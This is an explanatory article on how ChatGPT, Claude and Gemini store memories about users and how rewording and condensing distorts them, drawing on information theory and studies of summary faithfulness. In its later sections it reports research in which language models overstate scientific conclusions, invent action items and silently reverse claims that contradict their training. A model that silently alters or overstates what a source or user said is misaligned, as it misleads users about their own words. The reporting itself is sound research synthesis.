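# Paraphrase and compression distortion in chat assistants' stored memories of users

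## What chat assistants store about their users

A stored memory is text about a user that a chat assistant keeps and reads in later conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all store such memories. They need them because their language models, which produce text by continuing the text they receive, carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian and asks for recipes in May, the model can allow for her diet only if the assistant's software includes that fact in the text the model receives in May.

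Chat assistants mostly store notes about their users rather than the users' own words. In a step called extraction, a model reads the conversation and writes these notes. A note may be a memory entry, which is one short statement such as "User is vegetarian", or part of a memory summary, a longer text that a model composes from many conversations. A verbatim store instead keeps pieces of the transcript (the word-for-word text of a conversation) unchanged and searches them.

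Paraphrase distortion is a change in meaning caused by rewording a user's remark, and compression distortion is a change in meaning caused by leaving part of the remark out. A qualifier is a word or clause that limits a statement, such as "only if", "everywhere" or "for now". A hedge is a qualifier that marks uncertainty or hearsay, such as "probably" or "my sister thinks". A summary is faithful if the source supports everything the summary states, but a faithful summary can still omit what matters.

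People also condense remarks when they remember them. Gist memory is memory of a remark's meaning without its exact words, and verbatim memory is memory of the exact words.

### From a remark to a note

Suppose a user types, during a chat about something else, "I'll probably take the Lisbon job, but only if they let me work from home on Fridays." The companies that make chat assistants describe the steps such a remark goes through.

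The model first has to select the remark for storage. ChatGPT's original memory needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed. The Lisbon remark had no such cue, so it would probably have gone unrecorded. Current systems also save information without a request, and what they save depends on company policy as well as relevance. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, religion or politics, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history, even if the user asks, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If the user had added that the job also depended on her immigration status, the note would have omitted that condition under this policy.

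The assistant then rewords what the user said. "User is taking a job in Lisbon" drops her hedge and her condition, which is compression distortion. "User has decided to move to Portugal" adds a decision and a move that she never mentioned, which is paraphrase distortion. "User is considering a job in Lisbon" is faithful, but it still omits the Friday condition, which is the part she would need if she came back for help negotiating the contract.

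The assistant may already have older notes, such as "User lives near San Francisco". A plain list can hold both the old note and the new one. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott, that entries in its older list could contradict one another. Where a model maintains the memory in the background, it can rewrite the text instead. OpenAI gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. If the model makes that edit only because the date has passed, the memory can record a trip that the user cancelled and never mentioned again.

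Finally, the model reads the result in a later chat, together with the new question. OpenAI gives an example of a stale entry in which a user who is back home in California asks for take-out that is still open, and the answer lists all-night restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI also describes a user who prefers hotels with strong air conditioning. The sample answer calls air conditioning a "hard gate" and adds that "your requirement is unusually strict". OpenAI does not show what the user originally typed, so it is unclear whether the memory system overstated the preference or the user was that firm from the start.

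### ChatGPT

In April 2024, OpenAI launched saved memories, a list of entries that the model wrote only during a conversation and that stayed as written until someone changed them. In April 2025, the company added what it calls dreaming, a background process in which a model composes a memory from the chat history. This picked up things that users had mentioned in passing. For the next year, dreaming supplemented the list because, according to OpenAI, dreaming was never sufficient on its own.

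*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a spring 2025 post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, examines that version from the outside. The researcher got ChatGPT to reproduce the material it received at the start of a chat. This included the saved entries, one dated line each; a set of longer profile notes in a model's words; and about 40 recent chats, with every message the user had typed but none of the assistant's replies. Each profile note carried a confidence label, which was always "high" on the accounts examined. Users could neither inspect nor edit the profile. The researcher warns that a model asked to recite its own input can make things up, though he checked the findings on two accounts.

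On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a rebuilt version of ChatGPT's memory. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it replaces the bulleted list with a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. In OpenAI's own test of factual recall, the 2024 design scored 41.5 percent and the new one 82.8 percent. The test measures whether answers use the right facts, not how closely the notes follow the user's wording. Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

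When memory is on, the model may draw on the profile, the user's standing instructions, and past chats, files or connected email that the system selects as relevant. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a memory summary in which users can highlight a passage and correct it or type in a correction. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes the topic less likely to come up but does not delete the source material. The summary condenses the memory and may omit details that the model can still use, so a distorted detail can affect answers without appearing where the user would check for it.

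Since May 2026, users have had a second way to check. ChatGPT can show "memory sources" for an answer, which Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes as some of the context behind the personalization. Users can open a past chat from these sources, but OpenAI cautions that they may not cover every factor. OpenAI also describes no link from a line in the memory summary to the conversation it came from.

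Later changes have mostly concerned where memory applies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users could first confine an existing project's memory to that project, and let a temporary chat read stored memory without adding to it, in August 2026.

### Claude

Anthropic changed Claude's memory from one long text to many short ones. In the older design, which some Enterprise customers still have, a model summarized the user's chats and combined the results into a single synthesis, which the system refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to every new chat outside a project. The current design saves separate topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a deadline that moves to September. Claude takes the new date into account in the next conversation without the user having said "remember this".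 Users whom Anthropic had moved to the new design could export their old memory until 9 September 2026.

Saving during the chat makes the memory more current but can make it less accurate. A model that summarizes afterwards can use the whole conversation, while one that writes a note halfway through may record a plan that the user abandons ten minutes later. The note then stays wrong unless the model corrects it.

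Anthropic promises users more visibility into what is stored than OpenAI does. It says that everything Claude remembers is in the list of topics, and that users can open, edit or delete each one. A correction then applies to every later conversation. Users who allow sensitive topics also get a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. This seems to me the most useful moment to check a memory, since the original remark is still on the screen, but Anthropic describes such a notice only for sensitive material.

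### Gemini

Google began with the transcripts of users' chats. In February 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced that Gemini could recall a subscriber's earlier chats and use information from the relevant ones in its answers. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google extended this feature to free users outside Europe a year later. Gemini has also long had a list of explicit instructions, which users can edit or delete one by one. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Remember that I don’t own a car".

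What Gemini inferred from chats was harder to access until November 2026, when Google introduced a memory summary. The summary sorts personal details, which users can edit or remove, into categories such as background, relationships and work. Officially, it is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. Users can also see when Gemini added or changed an item, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). Neither report mentions a link from an item to the chat it came from.

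Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that Gemini refers to the user's saved chats and uses them to generate "personalised insights". The notice does not specify how much of an answer is based on the original messages and how much on the insights. A user can ask Gemini whether it used past chats, but the reply is also generated text, so it is weaker evidence than a link to the conversation.

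### The transcripts behind the notes

Besides the notes, ChatGPT keeps past chats in the user's history unless she deletes them, and Gemini keeps chats for 18 months by default, a period users can shorten, extend or make indefinite.

Claude comes closest to offering a verbatim store. On paid plans, users can ask about a past discussion, and Claude searches their old conversations using retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages and adds them to what the model reads. The search is visible in the chat, and the answer cites and links to the original conversations. A search within a project covers only that project's chats, and a search outside projects covers only chats that aren't in one.

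ChatGPT's access to past chats has changed. In spring 2025 the researcher at Embrace The Red asked it three times about very specific conversations from about a year earlier, and it found none of them. Today a past chat can appear among the sources of an answer, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not search the history for every response. The company does not specify on its help page whether, when ChatGPT does search, the model reads the original messages or notes made from them.

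Keeping the transcript helps correct a bad note only if someone goes back to it. When the user with the Lisbon offer asks about flats near the office, a model that has read "User is taking a job in Lisbon" has no obvious reason to look up what she said. She may not check either if the answer seems reasonable.

Sometimes there is nothing left to look up. Deleting a chat removes the user's words, but in some designs the note made from them stays:

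| Memory | After the user deletes the chat | Way back to the user's words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | The entry stays until the user deletes it separately | An answer can list the entry as a source; no link from the entry to its chat described | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, rebuilt memory | The user may also have to remove the detail from the memory summary | An answer's sources can open a past chat | OpenAI |
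| Claude, topics | The entry stays until the user deletes it separately | Citations when Claude searches past chats; none described for topics | Anthropic |
| Claude, older daily summary | The synthesis drops the conversation within 24 hours | Citations when Claude searches past chats | Anthropic |
| Gemini | Gemini stops using information from that chat to personalize answers | The saved chats themselves; no link from an item described | Google |

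## Why a condensed record cannot keep everything

Once a user deletes a chat and only the note remains, the assistant cannot recover what the note left out. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, makes this precise.

The theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and in general the uncertainty of a quantity A, called its entropy, is

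H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of A. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, uses playing cards as an example. Four equally likely suits have an entropy of 2 bits. If someone learns that the card is red, only two suits are left and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. The mutual information between two quantities is the size of this drop:

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

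Here H(A | X) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows X. In the card example, the mutual information between suit and color is 1 bit.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be a conversation, Z the record that a model writes from it, and A the true answer to a later question about the user. The data processing inequality is

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

In words, nobody can learn more about the answer from the record than from the conversation. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) apply this form of the inequality to AI memory in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*. They work at xmemory, which makes memory software.

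The proof is short. Suppose a reader has both the conversation and the record. The total amount she learns about A does not depend on which she reads first, so

I(A; X) + I(A; Z | X) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z)

The term I(A; Z | X) is what the record adds for someone who has already read the conversation. It is zero because the model made the record from the conversation. Since I(A; X | Z) cannot be negative, I(A; Z) cannot be larger than I(A; X). The loss is exactly I(A; X | Z), the amount that someone with the record would still learn by going back to the conversation.

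The inequality holds however capable the model is, and even if its wording is partly random. But X has to include everything the model read, including the user's email if the assistant also draws on it. The model's general knowledge of nursing or of Lisbon rents can improve its guesses, but a reader of the full conversation could use the same knowledge. If a model later rewrites the record without rereading the conversation, it can lose more information but cannot restore any.

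A summary sometimes keeps everything relevant to a question, and statisticians then call it a sufficient statistic. *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a series of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The number of heads contains everything the tosses reveal about the bias, but you can't work out from that number alone how the third toss landed. Similarly, "User is vegetarian" may be all an assistant needs to suggest a recipe, but it doesn't help if the user later asks what reasons she gave.

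### A nurse's remark

Suppose a nurse tells an assistant, "I might leave nursing if the night shifts don't change by spring." A nurse who talks about her job could have decided to leave, be leaning towards it, be wondering about it, or not be considering it. If these four stances are equally likely and a careful reader could tell which one is hers, the conversation provides the full 2 bits of information needed to identify her stance.

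Now suppose the memory software writes "User wants to leave nursing" for the first three stances and nothing for the fourth. It writes the note in three cases out of four, so the mutual information between stance and record is

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

The other 1.19 bits are lost. If there is no note, which happens a quarter of the time, a reader who knows how the software works can be sure that the nurse isn't considering leaving. If there is a note, three stances remain possible, and a guess among them has a one in three chance of being right. The reader's best guess is therefore right half the time (¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½), while someone who reads the conversation is right every time.

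Lack of space did not cause this loss. "User might leave nursing" is shorter than "User wants to leave nursing", and software that wrote "has decided to", "is inclined to" and "might" for the first three stances would have kept both bits. The inequality means that once a model has merged the stances, no later step can separate them without going back to the conversation or asking the nurse, but it does not force the model to merge them.

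The figure of one half also depends on the stances being equally likely. If 85 percent of such nurses were leaning towards leaving and 5 percent held each of the other stances, the best guess from the same record would be right 90 percent of the time.

### Kinds of change

A record of the nurse's remark can go wrong in several ways:

| Kind of change | Possible record | Effect on a later answer |
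|---|---|---|
| Omission | "User is a nurse" | The assistant doesn't know that she may leave |
| Lost condition | "User might leave nursing" | It suggests new careers, when she may want help getting her shifts changed |
| Lost hedge | "User will leave nursing if the night shifts don't change by spring" | It treats a possibility as a plan |
| Passing state turned into a trait | "User dislikes nursing" | It still assumes she is unhappy after her shifts have improved |
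| Added inference | "User is burned out" | It gives health advice based on something she never said |
| Wrong speaker | "Assistant advised user to leave nursing if the night shifts don't change by spring" | It presents her own idea as advice she received |
| Lost date | "User might leave nursing if the night shifts don't change" | In June, it can't tell that her deadline has passed |

The omission and the lost condition, hedge and date are compression distortion, while the trait, the inference and the wrong speaker are paraphrase distortion. "User will leave nursing if the night shifts don't change by spring" differs from her remark by little more than one word but is unfaithful to it, whereas the shorter "User might leave nursing" is still faithful.

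The data processing inequality deals with lost information, but a record can be false without losing any. Suppose the software always wrote "will" where a user had said "might", and "has" where a user had said "will". Someone who knew this rule could work out what each user had said. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that mutual information doesn't change when distinct messages swap labels, so by this measure the record would be perfect. A model that read the words literally would still be wrong about the nurse. Counting that error as a loss requires a measure of how much harm a wrong reading does.

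### Choosing what to drop

Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, includes such a measure. The rate is the number of bits the record may use. The distortion is a score for how bad it is to reconstruct one thing when the original was another. For any acceptable average distortion D, the theory gives the smallest rate that can achieve it:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂)

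The minimum is over all ways of producing a reconstruction X̂ whose average distortion is at most D.

Polyanskiy and Wu introduce the idea with a game. A player sees 100 random bits, may write down only 50, and must later guess all 100. If she copies half of them and guesses the rest, she gets 25 percent wrong on average. The best strategy gets about 11 percent wrong. On long strings, she can approach that figure by preparing a numbered list of possible strings in advance and writing down the number of the one closest to the string she sees. This spreads the errors over the whole string, so she can't be certain of any single bit.

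Spreading errors works well in the game because every wrong bit counts equally. In a stored memory, some mistakes do much more harm than others. A user with a nut allergy would be better off with a record that states the allergy exactly and omits her favorite films than with one that is slightly unreliable about everything. We can use rate-distortion theory to find the best trade-off only after someone has decided how much each mistake matters.

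Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply the theory to the memory of language models and assistants. They use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to show that a record with too few bits must lead to some wrong answers, whatever the design. If an answer has M possible values and entropy H(A), and the record can hold B bits, the error rate is at least

(H(A) − B − 1) / log₂ M

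If the answer to a question about a user is one of 1,024 equally likely numbers, its entropy is 10 bits, and a 3-bit record leads to a wrong answer at least 60 percent of the time. How far a record can shrink therefore depends on the questions it will be used to answer. A few bits are enough to sort users by broad interest, but storing exact figures takes many more.

Assistants usually write their notes before anyone has asked the question, which makes it much harder to choose what to keep. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts about a user, each as likely to be true as false. If the question were known in advance, a single bit could store the answer. Otherwise, the record has to cover all 100 facts. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* proves, for ordinary records as well as quantum ones, that letting a reader recover any one of m such facts with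 probability p takes at least (1 − H(p))m bits, where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. For 100 facts at 90 percent reliability, that is at least 54 bits. *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* applies the same bound to a database whose owner must let someone look up one entry without finding out which. A model that writes notes for unknown future questions is in much the same position.

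Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a record written without knowing the question needs extra bits roughly equal to the entropy of the question. For one question out of 100 equally likely ones, that is about 6.6 bits. The bound shows that this estimate can be far too low, since the difference here is more than 50 bits. Real facts about a person are neither unrelated nor evenly balanced, so the number of extra bits would be different for a chat assistant, but I see no reason to expect it to be small.

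Some details are still safe to forget. According to *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), for a given question, different histories can share one memory state without loss exactly when a single answer is best for all of them. The nurse's stance on nursing makes no difference if she asks for a pasta recipe, but it matters if she asks for help with a resignation letter, because a nurse who has decided to resign needs a draft and one who is only wondering may need to talk it over first. Checking histories in pairs is not enough, since every pair might share a best answer even when no single answer is best for the whole group.

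*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proves that finding the best way to group histories is NP-complete even with full information, so no known method solves every case quickly. The analysis also gives the software the question before it picks a memory state. An assistant writing a note in March doesn't yet have the question the user will ask in May.

### The case for condensing

The data processing inequality compares what an ideal reader could learn from the conversation and from the record. A real model falls short of that ideal and may answer better from a short note than from a transcript that contains more information. Chodrow points out that processing can reduce noise and make a calculation manageable, even though it can't create information.

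A transcript contains more information than a note, but the relevant part is harder to find. The nurse's remark might be one line among months of messages about rotas and recipes. If she writes in April, "They fixed the rota, so I'm staying," a search of her transcripts for "leave nursing" could return the old remark and miss the new one, which doesn't contain those words. A note that the model had updated to "User is staying in nursing" would give the right answer.

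Petrov and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They say that searching by similarity finds passages about a topic but doesn't guarantee that a passage contains the fact the user needs. It is especially weak on questions about absence, such as which options a team never revisited. They propose defining in advance which fields a record must contain. If a user says her team tried the database Postgres, found it too slow and switched to Redis for a particular job, the software stores Redis as active and Postgres as rejected. If a required field is empty, the software can report an error, whereas a prose summary can omit the same fact without anyone noticing.

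The company sells a product built this way, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The weakness is that someone has to choose the fields before knowing what questions will be asked. A form with a field for "career plans" and none for conditions would lose the nurse's night shifts, just as a prose note might. Experiments on memory software have begun to test how the gain in findability compares with the loss of detail.

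An assistant that also keeps the transcript can still recover what the note left out. Colaco and Lahjouji call this reversibility and argue that it usually matters more than a better way of scoring importance.

The theory can't show which details real models drop, or how often. The data processing inequality holds for any note, even a blank page, so it doesn't measure how much a note preserves. Rate-distortion theory could give figures, but only with a probability for each thing a user might mean and a measure of how serious each mistake would be. Polyanskiy and Wu add that the classical results assume that symbols are independent and that total distortion is the sum of each symbol's distortion. Neither assumption fits ordinary language, because words depend on one another and losing a single "if" can change the meaning of a whole sentence.

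Petrov and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to preserve the main story but risk losing less prominent details, such as exact values, negations, rejected options, units and times. This seems plausible, and the nurse's "if" and "by spring" look like such details. But it is a claim about how models write, so testing it requires comparing their notes with what users said.

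## Experiments on language-model summaries of documents and conversations

Researchers were comparing language models' summaries with their sources well before chat assistants had a memory. Most of these studies use scientific papers, chats, meetings and visits to the doctor, which are far longer than a user's remark about their job. This work is still the best general evidence of which details models lose or change when they condense a text.

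### Scientific conclusions that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models preserve the limits that scientists put on their findings. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. The newer ones were the versions of ChatGPT, LLaMA, Claude and DeepSeek in use in March 2025.

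They counted a conclusion as generalized if it had at least one of three features:

- It was generic, meaning that it described a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense rather than the past.
- It recommended an action.

A summary overgeneralized if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not. One abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

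Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Most models produced many more, and several produced more still when the request told them not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Generalized, simple request | Generalized, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
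| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output least random, cut the odds by 76 percent compared with a temperature of 0.7. Users of chat assistants usually can't change the temperature, but a company could set it to zero for the step that writes the notes.

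For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries by the medical experts who write for NEJM Journal Watch. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of a generalized conclusion that the experts' summaries had, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in frequency when an outcome is common. LLaMA 3.3's summaries had 39 times the odds of the original abstracts, yet 89 percent of them contained a generalized conclusion, only about four and a half times the abstracts' 20 percent. The comparison with experts also left out Claude, and experts writing for other experts are probably more careful than a university press office.

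One objection is that the method relies on grammar. If an abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer and the model wrote "is associated", the summary counted as broader than the abstract, though few readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalizations are justified and useful, but they did not judge which ones were.

Grammar matters more in a stored memory. Memory entries usually take a form like "User dislikes night shifts", which is generic and in the present tense, so Peters and Chin-Yee would count them as generalized. This form does no harm if the user said "I'm vegetarian". But if she said "I hated my night shifts last week", the entry presents her feeling about one week as a lasting preference.

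### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in that experiment, but the problem persists. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined research reports that newer systems had written from many documents. For each main conclusion, one automated agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no stronger than the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement.

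GPT 5.6 Sol materially overstated 25 to 27 percent of its conclusions, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Most of the overstatements were moderate. Less than 10 percent of conclusions from the GPT and Claude systems scored 4 or 5, compared with between 22 and 35 percent of Gemini's. Claude had stayed closest to the source in the 2025 experiment but not in this one, so a good result on one kind of summary may not carry over to another.

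GPT 5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, so some of its overstatement may come from not having read the source. A model writing a memory entry doesn't have this problem, because it has the conversation in front of it. These systems' task is more like writing a memory summary, for which a model has to merge months of conversations that may not agree with one another.

A model may also alter a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally accept in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99 percent of the versions that agreed but only 66.7 percent of those that contradicted.

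That gap includes refusals, which a reader can at least see. On safety topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the contradicting documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. The open model Tulu-3 70B, after training to favor some answers over others, silently reversed the claim in 46.9 percent. On political, historical and unsettled scientific questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6 percent of the time when simply asked for a summary.

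This suggests that the risk to stored memories is concentrated in remarks that conflict with what the model has already learned. A model has no prior information about whether a user likes Lisbon, but if she says that giving up sugar cured her asthma, it might "correct" the claim or leave it out. The assistant would then lack her own account of her health.

### Conversations

A summary of a conversation has to replace "I" and "you" with the right people. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, studied 192 conversations of 4 to 20 turns between a person and an AI assistant. The researchers asked LLaMA 3.3 70B to be faithful and include all necessary details, and it summarized each conversation in a short paragraph. Two trained annotators checked every summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled disagreements.

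| Error | Meaning | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Any added or altered content | Includes wrong speaker, wrong order, changed meaning, invented remarks and unsupported explanations | 70.3% |
| Viewpoint distortion | The summary presents what a speaker said as an established fact | 20.8% |
| Missed turn | The summary leaves out a whole turn | 29.7% |
| Missed detail | The summary leaves out any detail at all | 73.4% |

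Most types of added or altered content each occurred in about 15 to 30 percent of summaries. The 73.4 percent for missed details means little by itself, because Ramnath and colleagues describe the criterion as extremely harsh and any useful summary leaves out some details.

The kinds of errors differed by position. People often began by explaining why they wanted help, and the model tended to report that explanation as fact. It most often omitted turns from the middle of a conversation. Unsupported explanations clustered at the end of the summary, where the model often added a comment of its own. In one of the researchers' examples, the summary adds that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". A memory entry with the same kind of guess could affect answers for months.

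These conversations come from a 2022 dataset, and LLaMA 3.3 is no longer a leading model. A stronger model seems to make fewer mistakes, at least when it answers questions about a transcript. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested three models on 20 meeting transcripts. After each round, the testing software asked more of the kinds of question that had caused trouble. GPT-5.2-chat gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer to 5.2 percent of the questions, compared with 10.1 percent for GPT-4.1 and 15.3 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

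Those rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce because the software searched for failures. In a trial on five transcripts, the full search produced a failure rate of 7.1 percent, compared with 2.9 percent when the software chose at random which skills to test. All three models failed more often on informal design meetings than on parliamentary sessions, which suggests they may also do worse on chats, since those are usually informal.

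Among the failures, 27.3 percent were paraphrases that overstated the speaker's confidence, 16.9 percent were unjustified quantities and 16 percent named the wrong speaker. Naming the wrong speaker became rarer as models improved. The strongest model's distinctive mistake was inventing action items, tasks that nobody in the meeting had agreed to do.

### What counts as an error

Reported error rates for LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries vary widely with the definition of error. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 16.4 percent on the FaithJudge leaderboard. Ramnath and colleagues found added or altered content in 70.3 percent of the model's summaries, and Peters and Chin-Yee found generalized conclusions in 89 percent. The studies used different texts as well as different tests. A summary that invents nothing can still put two turns in the wrong order or omit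 the length of a clinical trial.

On the same leaderboard, the rates for selected models ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. All of these models are now more than a year old. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, has introduced a harder set of articles designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so comparing scores across the old and new sets is not a fair way to measure progress.

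### Notes of medical visits

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. These notes are closer to stored memories of users, because a model condenses what a patient says about herself. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis to assess drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18 percent omitted something the physician would have included, 11.5 percent contained invented information, and 9.3 percent contained something real that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. Errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected appeared in 5.3 percent.

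Some of the examples resemble errors in a chat assistant's memory. One draft included an instruction to take a medicine "for one month" when the physician had made continuing it conditional. Another listed an anxiety medication as the patient's when it was her spouse's. A third listed her blood test as due in one week instead of one week before her next appointment.

The physicians judged the drafts from memory, usually on the same day, rather than against a recording. A physician who had forgotten a remark would not notice that it was missing, so the real rate of omissions may have been higher than 18 percent.

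Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report a more systematic check of three commercial scribes. Each scribe processed the same 142 consultations, and 31.3 percent of the 565 resulting notes had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures involved allergies and medication that the notes left out or recorded wrongly. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none could have happened. The full census, *One note in three* (2026), sorts 618 findings into 17 subcategories.

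Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86.3 percent of all errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports omissions by all six scribes it compares and overgeneralized statements by three.

Doctors' notes are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each. In the larger collection, 56 percent of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some notes also recorded a doctor's tentative remark about a bruise as a definite diagnosis. A short clinical note can omit facts for good reason, so these counts exaggerate the harm, but people and models do make some of the same changes.

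### Why omissions are harder to detect

Most measures of faithfulness start from the summary. They split it into separate claims and check each one against the source, which gives the summary's precision:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Recall starts from the source:

recall = important facts that the summary preserves ÷ all important facts in the source

Suppose four facts matter in the nurse's remark about leaving her job: she is a nurse, she might leave, it depends on the night shifts, and her deadline is spring. "User is a nurse" has 100 percent precision and 25 percent recall. "User is a nurse and will leave if the night shifts don't change by spring" scores 75 percent on both, because "will" should be "might". Someone who measured only precision would prefer the first note, which is useless if she asks for help with her shifts.

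*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) observes that early methods concentrated on precision and neglected recall. Part of the reason is that measuring recall requires a list of the important facts, and people disagree about what belongs on it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omission also leaves no text for a checker to examine.

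Fox and colleagues tested how well language models detect omissions compared with added or altered facts in consultation notes. They made flawed copies of accurate notes, removing one fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in another 202, then asked language models to score both versions against the transcript. Guessing would give the flawed copy the lower score half the time. Across eight judge designs, the models scored the flawed copy lower for 79 to 94 percent of the added or altered facts, but for only 50 to 63 percent of the omissions. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not make the models reliable judges.

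The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading.

The results of Ramnath and colleagues partly fit this explanation. They had language models judge whether a summary mentioned each turn of a conversation. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 83 percent, where guessing would give 50, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 60. Neither model was much better than chance at detecting when a summary had changed the meaning of a remark, scoring 55 and 52 percent. Automated checks can therefore miss paraphrase distortion as well as compression distortion, even though an altered remark,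 unlike an omitted one, leaves text to check.

Writing more can reduce omissions but add errors. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026), GPT-5.1 made the most claims and left very little uncovered, but it also made the highest number of unsupported or inaccurate claims.

Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, found another way to decide which facts matter. They trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, so that it learned which sentences of a medical record clinicians tend to keep. The model then flags such sentences when an AI summary leaves them out. This works because hospitals have large archives of human summaries, but nobody has a comparable archive of notes that users wrote about themselves for an assistant to read later.

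### From a summary to a memory entry

None of these percentages is an error rate for stored memories. The summaries in *DIAL-SUMMER* averaged a little over four sentences, and an error could occur in any of them. Viewpoint distortion affected 20.8 percent of the summaries, usually in one sentence each, or about 5 percent of all sentences. If a memory entry were as prone to added errors as one of those sentences, the error rate would be much lower per entry than per summary, but a user with hundreds of entries could still have many wrong ones.

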